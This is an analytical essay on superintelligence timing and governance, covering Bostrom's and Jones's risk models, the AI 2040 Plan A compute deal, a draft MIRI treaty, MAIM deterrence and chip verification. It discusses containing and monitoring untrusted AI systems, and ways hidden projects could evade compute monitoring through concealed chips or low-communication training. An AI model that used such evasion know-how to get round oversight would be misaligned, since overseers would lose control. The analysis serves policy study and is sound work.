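Changing the assumed gain in life expectancy is the only change here that reverses the advice to launch at once, and it also lowers the 97% cutoff to 33%. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. That is reasonable if superintelligence can stop aging, but nobody knows how soon it could do so or how long the treatments would take to reach everyone.

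Ordinary medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called this the most obvious alternative way to save the same people and complained that the paper treats it as a sensitivity check. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait optimal. In the paper's scenario with a burst of safety progress and a 50% initial risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality falls before launch to the level expected after a successful one.

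Averages don't show how the benefits are shared. If AI killed 97% of people and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so the basic model would count this as an improvement. In the third row of the table, nine tenths of people get no extra years, so any risk is too high for them, even though an early launch is still better on average.

Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore mean launching sooner. Jones similarly expects poor people to accept larger gambles for higher living standards. Both conclusions assume that the poor would receive the benefits. If whoever controls the AI keeps the benefits, the poor have the least reason to accept the risk.

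The models also leave out failures worse than death. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that a few powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that servitude makes no economic sense when machines do everything better, but conceded that this wouldn't prevent cruelty. If every failure were as bad as success is good, the 97% cutoff would fall to about 49%.

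The rate of safety progress matters at least as much. Under Bostrom's formula, if the initial risk is 20%, waiting is better only if the risk falls by more than about 9% a year. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk, so they can hardly tell whether it is falling by 8% or 12% a year. The risk could even rise if a delay lets less careful developers take the lead.

Decision-makers can handle this uncertainty by choosing a policy instead of a date. Bostrom models people who don't know the initial risk but learn about it from repeated safety tests, launching early if the system passes and later if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing helps in both scenarios if decision-makers are willing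 to act on the results.

The advice to hurry now and pause later depends on researchers learning quickly from the finished system and on developers actually pausing. Researchers may not learn quickly if they can't trust the AI that helps them. If competition prevents the pause, people face the full 20% risk instead of about 10%. Whether anyone could enforce a pause is a separate problem, but a planner who expects no pause can't count on that reduction when deciding whether to hurry.

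### Counting future people

In the waiting example, people should build now if the risk falls by only 2% a year. That advice is based only on the interests of people alive today, some of whom would die during the wait. People born after the launch lose nothing by the delay, but extinction would prevent them from ever existing. If all future people together count as much as everyone now alive, the harms and benefits of a short wait exactly balance. If they count for more, waiting is better.

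The best wait can then be very long. If future people count nine times as much as present people, it is about 130 years, assuming that safety work continues at the same rate and nothing else destroys humanity. If other disasters carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction (included in the 1% mortality), it falls to about 50 years. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile from an impersonal perspective if they reduce the risk of extinction.

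Risks other than AI can also justify some haste for humanity as a whole. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

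Jones found that giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. When AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. At such a low discount rate, halving mortality makes the future about eleven times as valuable, so even a one-in-eleven chance of reaching that future is worth taking.

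Part of this effect comes from faster population growth, since the model keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. But Jones gets a similar result with a fixed number of births each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan then eventually doubles the population, so a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange.

These cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. If a later generation could adopt a safer version, most future people would get the longer lives anyway, and the argument for accepting a 91% risk would no longer hold. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI for as long as doing so can reduce the risk. Jones also concedes that the paper treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse.

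### Preferences and consent

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that its ethical framework settles the answer in advance. He argued that if only people now alive matter, and only AI can make them nearly immortal, then they should gamble on AI. By the same reasoning, he said, earlier generations should have risked human extinction for even a slim chance of immortality.

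Bostrom replied that this view could be one component of a more plausible moral outlook, and that philosophers often study such components separately. He added that governments place little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

I think the method is legitimate, but Habryka is right about how much the conclusion depends on it. In the waiting example, giving all future generations together only a little more weight than the present one is enough to reverse the advice to build now. The paper says it considers only existing people, but then calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that condition, and readers are likely to remember the analogy.

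Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people want. They may want their children to live happily, or the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. The first reply is fair. The second is less convincing, because if existing people want humanity to continue, that is one of their interests, and it should count even if only existing people's interests count.

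The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related objection in *Full speed ahead!*, that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom had already argued, in reply to Kulveit, that one can study the tradeoffs in a decision without settling who should make it. A surgeon can likewise calculate that an operation would lengthen a patient's life and still need the patient's permission.

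### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones's first paper left out spending on safety. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones supposes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies typically value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. The United States lost about 4% of GDP limiting the spread of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

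In the baseline case, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

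Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, still ignoring future people. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the rest, it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, it would also be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective.

In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right amount to spend is far more than anyone spends now, but that each AI lab keeps racing, partly because it thinks it may be safer than its rivals.

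More spending on safety could make it better to launch later. In the waiting example, if the extra money raised the yearly reduction in risk from 2% to 10%, the advice would change from building now to waiting about eight years, because each year of delay would reduce the risk more.

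## AI 2040, Plan A: supposing verification and political will

Anyone who wants to pause before launching superintelligence has to get rivals to pause too. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a plan for doing this. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and spend the time on alignment. Thomas Larsen started the project, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, and the five other authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt.

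The plan needs a reliable way for each government to check how the other uses its chips, and leaders who will accept such checks. AI 2040 argues that engineers could soon provide the checks, but it assumes without argument that American leaders will want them.

### The plan, year by year

The plan is also called Plan A, and its authors wrote it as a story.

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | AI advances much as in *AI 2027*. Repeated alarms convince American officials that they can't control the race alone. |
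| 2029 | The United States and China make a hurried first deal and stop large-scale AI research for about six months. |
| 2030 | Inspectors and monitoring equipment are in place, and development resumes under agreed limits. |
| 2031–2034 | Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Other countries join. From 2033, a "citizen's dividend" pays each person $25,000 a year. |
| 2035 | Development pauses with AI at about the level of the best human experts. The dividend reaches $1.6 million. |
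| 2035–2040 | Millions or billions of these AIs work on alignment and on most other problems. |
| 2040 | Governments give AI that they now trust the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows. |

The deal mainly covers chips, because chips are easier to count than ideas. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The two governments order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to check. To find the chips already in use, the governments follow sales records and look for data centers that draw as much power as a city. They then move those chips to data centers that both sides can audit.

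Each country still regulates its own companies, but almost all AI research becomes public, including algorithms, code and records of training runs. Only the model weights and some of the data stay secret. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the plan's supplements, gives several reasons for this "total research transparency". Outside experts could check a company's argument that its next model is safe. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors would see each one immediately.

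To discourage either side from leaving the deal, Plan A has each put its newest data centers within reach of the other's weapons, including some American ones in Mongolia. It calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Until researchers can trust the AIs, the plan relies on containing and monitoring them. Plan A expects this to work up to about the level of top human experts, but not for superintelligence.

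*Introducing Plan A* argues against a delay much longer than a decade or two. The longer an AI deal lasts, the more time a hidden project has to succeed and the more chances the deal has to collapse. The paper gives the example of New START, a nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous AI that needs a giant data center today might eventually need only a university's computers.

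### What the authors suppose and what they argue for

Plan A is a recommendation that openly assumes wise American leaders. Other countries in the story still act in their own interests and cheat when it helps them. This setup lets readers ask whether any plan would work under such leaders. If none would, there would be little point in trying to persuade real leaders to adopt one.

The authors then have to argue for everything that doesn't follow from American wisdom:

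- China would agree to the deal, because it has similar fears about AI and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.
- Engineers could have the monitoring technology ready in one to two years.
- The two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips.
- A hidden project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build a superintelligence.

A critical review, also titled *AI 2040*, challenges the claim about China. The reviewer puts the American lead at about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink. China already leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else, and a confident rising power may not think it needs one of the most invasive deals in history. A Plan A author replied that if China catches up, it will have less reason to make a deal but America will have more, because the country falling behind has more to gain.

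A deal requires both governments to want it at the same time. A country that is clearly ahead has little reason to sign. The best moment might be when each fears it is losing, which is possible but may not last long.

A commenter on the forum version of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* noticed a less visible assumption, that China is a single actor, even though the story distinguishes between the interests of the American president, Congress and company heads. A deal that makes ordinary Chinese citizens rich might reduce the power of the few leaders who would have to sign it. Another reader answered that those leaders would lose even more power if America won the race. This is reasonable if those leaders expect America to win, but the reviewer is unsure that they will.

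The plan also supposes that American officials will not only sign a deal but run it well for ten years, deciding which algorithms are too dangerous and when to raise the ceiling. The transparency supplement expresses more worry about poor regulation than about hidden projects. It considers the plan more likely to fail because regulators make bad decisions than because China cheats.

### How long a hidden project would need

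The claim about hidden projects is the easiest to test with arithmetic. Suppose the deal begins when developers are one year away from superintelligence, and a hidden project has 1.5% of the compute they would have used. If progress is proportional to compute, the project will need about 67 years (1/0.015) to do that year's work. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, it will need about eight years.

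| Hidden share of compute | Years needed if progress is proportional to compute | Years needed if progress follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 67 | 8 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 |

The right rule depends partly on who does the research. In the equation that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If humans do the research and the hidden project has as many of them as its competitors, only compute falls to 1.5%, and the year's work takes about 6.6 years. If AI does the research, the researchers run on the same scarce chips, so labor also falls to 1.5% and the work takes 67 years. But small projects duplicate less work, which moves the answer back toward the square-root rule.

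The model behind AI 2040 gives a similar answer. In a branch of the story about a hidden Chinese project, the project reaches superintelligence in about 2044, 14 years after the deal takes full effect. A reader on the AI Futures Project thread asked why one year's work should take so long. One of the authors replied that the project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit of compute). The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them doing AI research. The project would therefore have 0.5% of the research compute, for which the square-root rule also gives 14 years. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the model includes much that the rule leaves out.

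A different estimate of the number of hidden chips would change the result considerably. According to the supplement on hidden projects, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of the team's open questions, quoted this range and put the median estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the reply. With that many chips, the square-root rule gives about eight years instead of 14. One of the authors pointed out that the estimate doesn't yet allow for the chance that someone finds the chips later.

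The comparison with the whole world's research compute may also be too favorable to the plan. In a race, a single company might build superintelligence with a quarter of that compute. A project with 500,000 chips would then have 2% as much compute as the company, and the square-root rule gives seven years.

Chip failures would also slow the hidden project. A commenter on the thread noted that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them might have few left after a decade. The same commenter put the chance that espionage would discover the project at over 70%. An author also thought discovery was very likely, and expected new technology such as lie detectors to make the two governments confident by 2040 that no hidden project existed.

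"AI 2040, Plan A" puts the chance that a hidden project wins at less than 10% and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog replied that slowing America down might be a goal in itself, so China could gain by signing the deal and cheating even if the hidden project failed. The break-even formula supports part of this objection, because a 10% chance is worth taking if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from failure. For a government, the gain from controlling the first superintelligence might far exceed that threshold unless the punishment for cheating was severe. So "Plan A" also needs to show that a government caught cheating would lose a great deal, which the threat to destroy data centers is partly meant to ensure.

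### Publishing the algorithms

These calculations assume that the hidden project learns nothing from outside, but it could read nearly all the published research. The transparency supplement very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects with total research transparency, 47% if auditors filter what leaves the data centers, and 14% if researchers have to stay inside.

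AI 2040 accepts the leak for the sake of better regulation. To limit the damage, it proposes that companies improve AI mainly by adding compute, which a hidden project can't copy from a published paper. This works only if regulators can greatly slow the discovery of new algorithms.

The next table shows how long a hidden project with 1.5% of the compute would need if 67% of the outside world's algorithmic progress helped it directly. One unit of progress is the amount made in one year of racing.

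| Outside algorithmic progress, compared with a race | Years needed if proportional to compute | Years needed if square root |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 8 |
| 10% | 12 | 5 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 |

At 50%, the choice between the two rules hardly matters, because most of the project's progress comes from outside. The table probably exaggerates the danger, since some algorithms are useful only with far more compute than the project has. Josephson's work, described earlier, suggests that this could be true of most algorithms. But even if only a fifth of outside progress helped the project, the project would need between four and nine years in the 50% case.

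One commenter expected regulators to do no better than 50%. In their example, an Indian company publishes a paper about making its AI smoother to use. American academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter, but the regulator has only 200 employees, many of them busy with other complaints. By the time it contacts the Indian government, European and American companies have copied the method. The president could demand that everyone abandon the method, but has a war and an environmental conference to deal with.

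AI 2040 had hoped that publishing discoveries would itself slow research, because companies couldn't profit from them. This is doubtful, since academics have always published, and being first can still be valuable. Another commenter reports that Romeo Dean, who led the plan's verification research, conceded in a podcast that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation. The plan therefore depends even more on the regulators that AI 2040 already worries about.

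Some readers would restrict publication instead. One feared that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and wanted to criminalize spreading such discoveries. An author replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there was enough political will. Another participant noted that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the algorithm and could use it in secret. Secrecy might delay such a discovery, but no version of the plan could do much to verify compliance afterward, because the plan assumes throughout that superintelligence needs a lot of compute.

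### Open questions about verification

The 98.5% estimate concerns where the chips are. Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, because the plan lets most of them run existing AI models but not train new ones. A published assessment by a self-described non-expert gives a useful target for slowing illegal training in the monitored data centers. If hidden chips are only 0.1% of the total, which is Plan A's most optimistic estimate, slowing that training by a factor of 1,000 is enough, because beyond that the hidden chips are the larger problem.

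Nobody has yet shown that monitoring can do this without making ordinary use of AI much more expensive or exposing secrets. The assessment leaves several questions open:

- Inspectors could limit how fast groups of chips communicate, because training usually requires much more communication than running a model. But researchers are developing training methods that need less. A rough calculation for one of them gives a slowdown of only about 10 times.
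- Inspectors could regularly erase the chips' memory. In an early test, this took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes that might not have been erased.
- Inspectors could repeat a sample of the computations to check them. It is unclear how they would recognize new kinds of training, or how they would avoid learning companies' secrets and users' private messages.
- Cryptographic proofs could protect those secrets, but in one experiment a proof took over a million times as much computing as the original task.

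The assessment's writer thought the proofs might take an acceptable amount of computation, because inspectors could ask for proof of only one output in a billion. One of the plan's authors admitted overlooking this. But specialists had told the author that the proofs might take thousands of times more computation than that, since a proof may have to cover all the text the model has read. The writer and the author had not settled whether this was necessary.

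The estimate of one to two years is therefore a forecast about unfinished research. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more.

A complete halt would be easier to verify, because inspectors would only have to check that nobody was doing large-scale research. According to the transparency supplement, declarations and physical inspections should be enough. In the story, governments impose such a halt in 2029, before the better technology is ready. If that technology took five years instead of two, the governments could extend the halt, but they would lose the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive.

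### Disagreements under the deal

Even with perfect monitoring, the two governments would disagree about what to allow. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because nobody can fully test such an AI before its release. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

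The critical review objects that the deal is incomplete because Plan A has detailed arrangements for the parties to destroy each other's data centers but hardly any for settling the disagreements that come first. Treaties usually include procedures for settling disputes so that the outcome doesn't depend entirely on who is stronger. One Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea, and that publishing research and letting governments improvise would still be a large improvement on the present.

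That reply is convincing if the deal is already in force. But the reviewer's main concern was that nobody would sign it. A government would be exchanging an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one, because its greatest rival could then cripple its economy. If China depended less on AI than America did, it might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centers. The threat is also harder to manage than nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect missiles, while experts might disagree about whether an AI is becoming dangerous.

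Privacy is another problem. If most of the economy runs on AI in monitored data centers, governments could read nearly everything people do with it. The plan guarantees full privacy only for weaker models on a small share of the chips. The author answered that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. The author also said the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use. If so, the plan doesn't depend on its limits on privacy, and the authors could give up some of them to win support.

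A reader of the AI Futures Project blog noticed that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the story, although it has the legal means and many voters dislike the companies. The reader argued that if politicians believe superintelligence is near, they won't leave it in private hands, and if they don't believe it, they have no reason to make a deal with China.

Nationalization might not affect the inspections much, since Chinese auditors could visit a government data center as well as a private one. It would weaken the plan's protections against concentrated power more. The plan relies on many companies in many countries having similar AI, so that users can switch and competitors can report abuses. A government that owned all the American companies would be regulating itself, and published research would be one of the few remaining checks on it.

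### How much political will to suppose

The authors also describe alternatives to Plan A. The main difference between them is how much governments are willing to do.

| Plan | Political will supposed | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Too little to stop the race | Superintelligence arrives in about 2030 or 2031 | Almost no time to make it safe |
| B | More than in a race, but less than Plan A needs | Development is faster than in Plan A, and fewer companies and countries have the best AI | Less time and more concentrated power |
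| A | Enough for a US-China deal that lasts ten years | Superintelligence arrives in about 2040 | Regulators may fail, or a hidden project may succeed |
| S | Enough to stop large-scale AI research for decades | Governments allow no new frontier models | The deal may collapse before the world is ready |

Someone who supposes very little political will has to prepare for Plan D, even though Plan A would be better. But if we suppose enough political will for Plan A, we should also ask whether it would be enough for Plan S. A commenter raised this question and suggested that the two governments go further by destroying most AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories. If the deal then collapsed, the race couldn't resume at full speed for 10 to 20 years.

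One of the authors answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but objected that a hidden project becomes more dangerous when everyone else has less compute. A project with 100,000 chips has 0.05% of the world's compute if there are 200 million chips, but it might have the largest AI data center in the world if governments have destroyed nearly all the others. The commenter replied that such a project could do less harm in a world without huge data centers and robot factories for its AI to take over.

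Plan A has the opposite weakness. Davidson criticizes it for accumulating "dry tinder", meaning compute that companies could quickly redirect to research if the deal collapsed. According to the critical review, the plan would eventually allow up to 100 billion H100-equivalents to run AI without any guarantee of privacy, 500 times the 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. By the square-root rule, a race that resumed with all of them would be about 22 times as fast as one with 200 million. Plan A adds compute because hidden projects can't copy it, but this makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. The list of open questions suggests studying a version of Plan A that limits compute instead, which would also be easier to enforce.

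The choice between Plans A and S also depends on how long political will lasts. If a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 28% chance of lasting 25. Plan A gives voters large benefits while it runs, which might help the deal last, whereas under Plan S they would give up those benefits. The commenter was more hopeful that a serious pause would last, and thought the world could plausibly progress as far toward democracy and peace in the next hundred years as Europe has since 1926. But at a 5% yearly risk, a deal has less than a 1% chance of lasting a hundred years. Governments could therefore have enough will to start either plan, but only enough to finish Plan A.

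Kokotajlo and his coauthors think there is a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. If they do, Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. On these figures, the chance that governments adopt such a plan and the world avoids total catastrophe is roughly 4–17%. This is no reason to reject the plan if the alternatives are worse, but anyone working toward it should also prepare for the more likely case in which governments don't adopt it.

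Timing may be the hardest part, because waiting makes a deal easier to reach but harder to enforce. In a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the authors expected political will to grow as AI has larger effects on the world, but warned that hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal starts late. If only three months of research remained when the deal began, a hidden project with 1.5% of the compute would need about two years by the square-root rule, instead of eight.

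The author thought the story's deal would work well because it begins a year before an Automated Coder exists, and would have worried much more about cheating if the deal began at that point or later. But in November 2026, the team forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced system, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down. A deal in 2029 would then be too late, and governments would have to stop AI development before the monitoring technology is ready. This may be why the team now wants an industry-wide pause first and the international agreement afterwards.

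## Arms-control proposals: supposing cheating can be detected

Plan A would let AI development continue under inspection. Two other proposals aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence for now. Researchers at MIRI want a treaty that bans dangerous AI development, which would require inspectors who can find hidden chips. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors want governments to threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence. Those governments would need to know what is happening inside data centers they can already see.

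### A ban that depends on finding chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would mainly limit the number of computing operations in a training run and the size of chip clusters.

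| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Owner must place it in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days |

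These limits are strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, would have been illegal, since it took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24 if run efficiently, so a banned training run on an unmonitored cluster would be impractical.

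A limit on compute would eventually stop working without a limit on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained within the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. The treaty therefore restricts research on more efficient training, training across many separate sites, and better AI chips. It still allows work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

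Scher and colleagues set out their key assumptions by answering objections. Several explain why they want a long ban. They think that alignment is probably hard, that nobody can count on AI to solve it, that nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, and that better defenses would not be enough. They also expect the race to carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule than the treaty's surveillance would. Other assumptions determine whether the ban could work:

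- Leaders would agree to it if they understood the danger.
- Governments can find the chips that already exist, as well as track new ones.
- Governments can stop research that would make training much cheaper.
- Building dangerous AI will continue to take many specialized chips.
- Verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty can stop a violator, even though the chips still exist.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet, but the assumption about finding chips gets less attention than it needs. They say a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and say that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The treaty's limit is 16. To enforce it, each government would have to search its own territory while foreign inspectors watched, and Scher and colleagues concede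 that a government could undermine its own search. By the arithmetic above, a cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the 10^24 limit in little more than a day, so finding only the largest data centers would not enforce the ban.

The treaty depends much less on new technology once inspectors have found the chips. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. If monitoring technology failed, the world would lose some useful computing, but the ban would still hold.

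This fallback has probably become more disruptive since 2025. Scher and colleagues thought monitoring would be easier because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up such research considerably. Inspectors would therefore have to check how people use existing models as well as whether anyone is training new ones, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be. If it proved too difficult, the treaty would require companies to switch off AI services that many people rely on.

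### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call a treaty without verification "toothless", because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on itself. They instead expect fear of sabotage to keep states from racing ahead. If one state seemed about to build superintelligence, its rivals would feel threatened whether or not it could control the result, and would disable the project. They might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers.

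They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and consider it the default because it requires no treaty. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the argument is partly a forecast of what frightened governments will do.

To deter a rival's dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it, a state has to detect the project in time, be able to disable it, and convince the rival that it would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI companies are easy to spy on and large data centers are hard to protect. To make the threat believable, they want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate. They also want states to use the threat to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs a chatbot.

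"Superintelligence Strategy" aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help. A satellite can show that a rival has a huge data center, but not whether a recursion has started inside it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics, including David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, who argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. They reply that most projections give months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines. A government that needs three months to notice a recursion and one month to act can stop one that lasts a year but not one that lasts three months. An earlier red line would give the government more time, but the forbidden activity would be less alarming, so a threat to attack over it would be harder to believe.

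Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that even a believable threat might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. By the break-even formula, a state that would lose only an investment worth a tenth of the prize is deterred only if it thinks sabotage is more than 91% likely. A state might believe there is an 80% chance that its rival will see the project in time, an 80% chance that a rival who sees it can stop it, and an 80% chance that a rival who can stop it will. It would then think sabotage only 51% likely, which would be enough to deter it if sabotage also brought penalties as large as the prize.

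Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and ignoring warnings would reveal its intentions. This is plausible, but it supports the more modest claim that threats can slow a race. Hendrycks and Khoja still think that in practice a state facing such a response would not race.

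Rehman and colleagues also warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and Jason Ross Arnold raised a similar concern about sudden, unforeseen advances. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that any race to superintelligence has these problems and that their proposals for inspection and communication would reduce them. That may show that MAIM doesn't cause the problems, but it doesn't show that deterrence works when governments have poor intelligence. If a government thinks that missing a dangerous project is nine times as bad as attacking a harmless one, it should attack whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit harmless projects.

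Other disputes about MAIM depend less on detection. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a large one. Critics also complained that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can work. They point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond to one. Vague threats may have helped, but rivals could have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

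### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for inspectors, checking that declared computing follows the rules and establishing that nobody is doing undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent approaches for overseeing projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The table adds time estimates from Scher and colleagues and from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

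| Approach | Where it stands | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Some exist, but rival governments can't yet rely on them | Two to five years, plus one to four years to install |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Need development and testing | Several months at best |
| Sensors that measure power use and other physical signs | Need development and testing | Several months at best |
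| Whistleblower programs | Governments could set them up now | Little |
| Interviews with staff | Governments could begin now | Little |
| National intelligence work | Governments already do it | None |

Using several approaches together can make up for the weakness of each. If each has a 30% chance of revealing a violation and they are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the six will reveal it. For the three available now, which all rely on people, the chance is 66%. But whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on whether the same staff stay loyal to the project, so they may fail together. They will also become less useful as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

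Inspectors can also visit data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which are designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

### Assuming the worst

Harack and colleagues wanted conclusions that would survive changes in technology and politics, so they deliberately made verification difficult for themselves. They assumed that:

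- developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do;
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work;
- treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

They then asked which agreements governments could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

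| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

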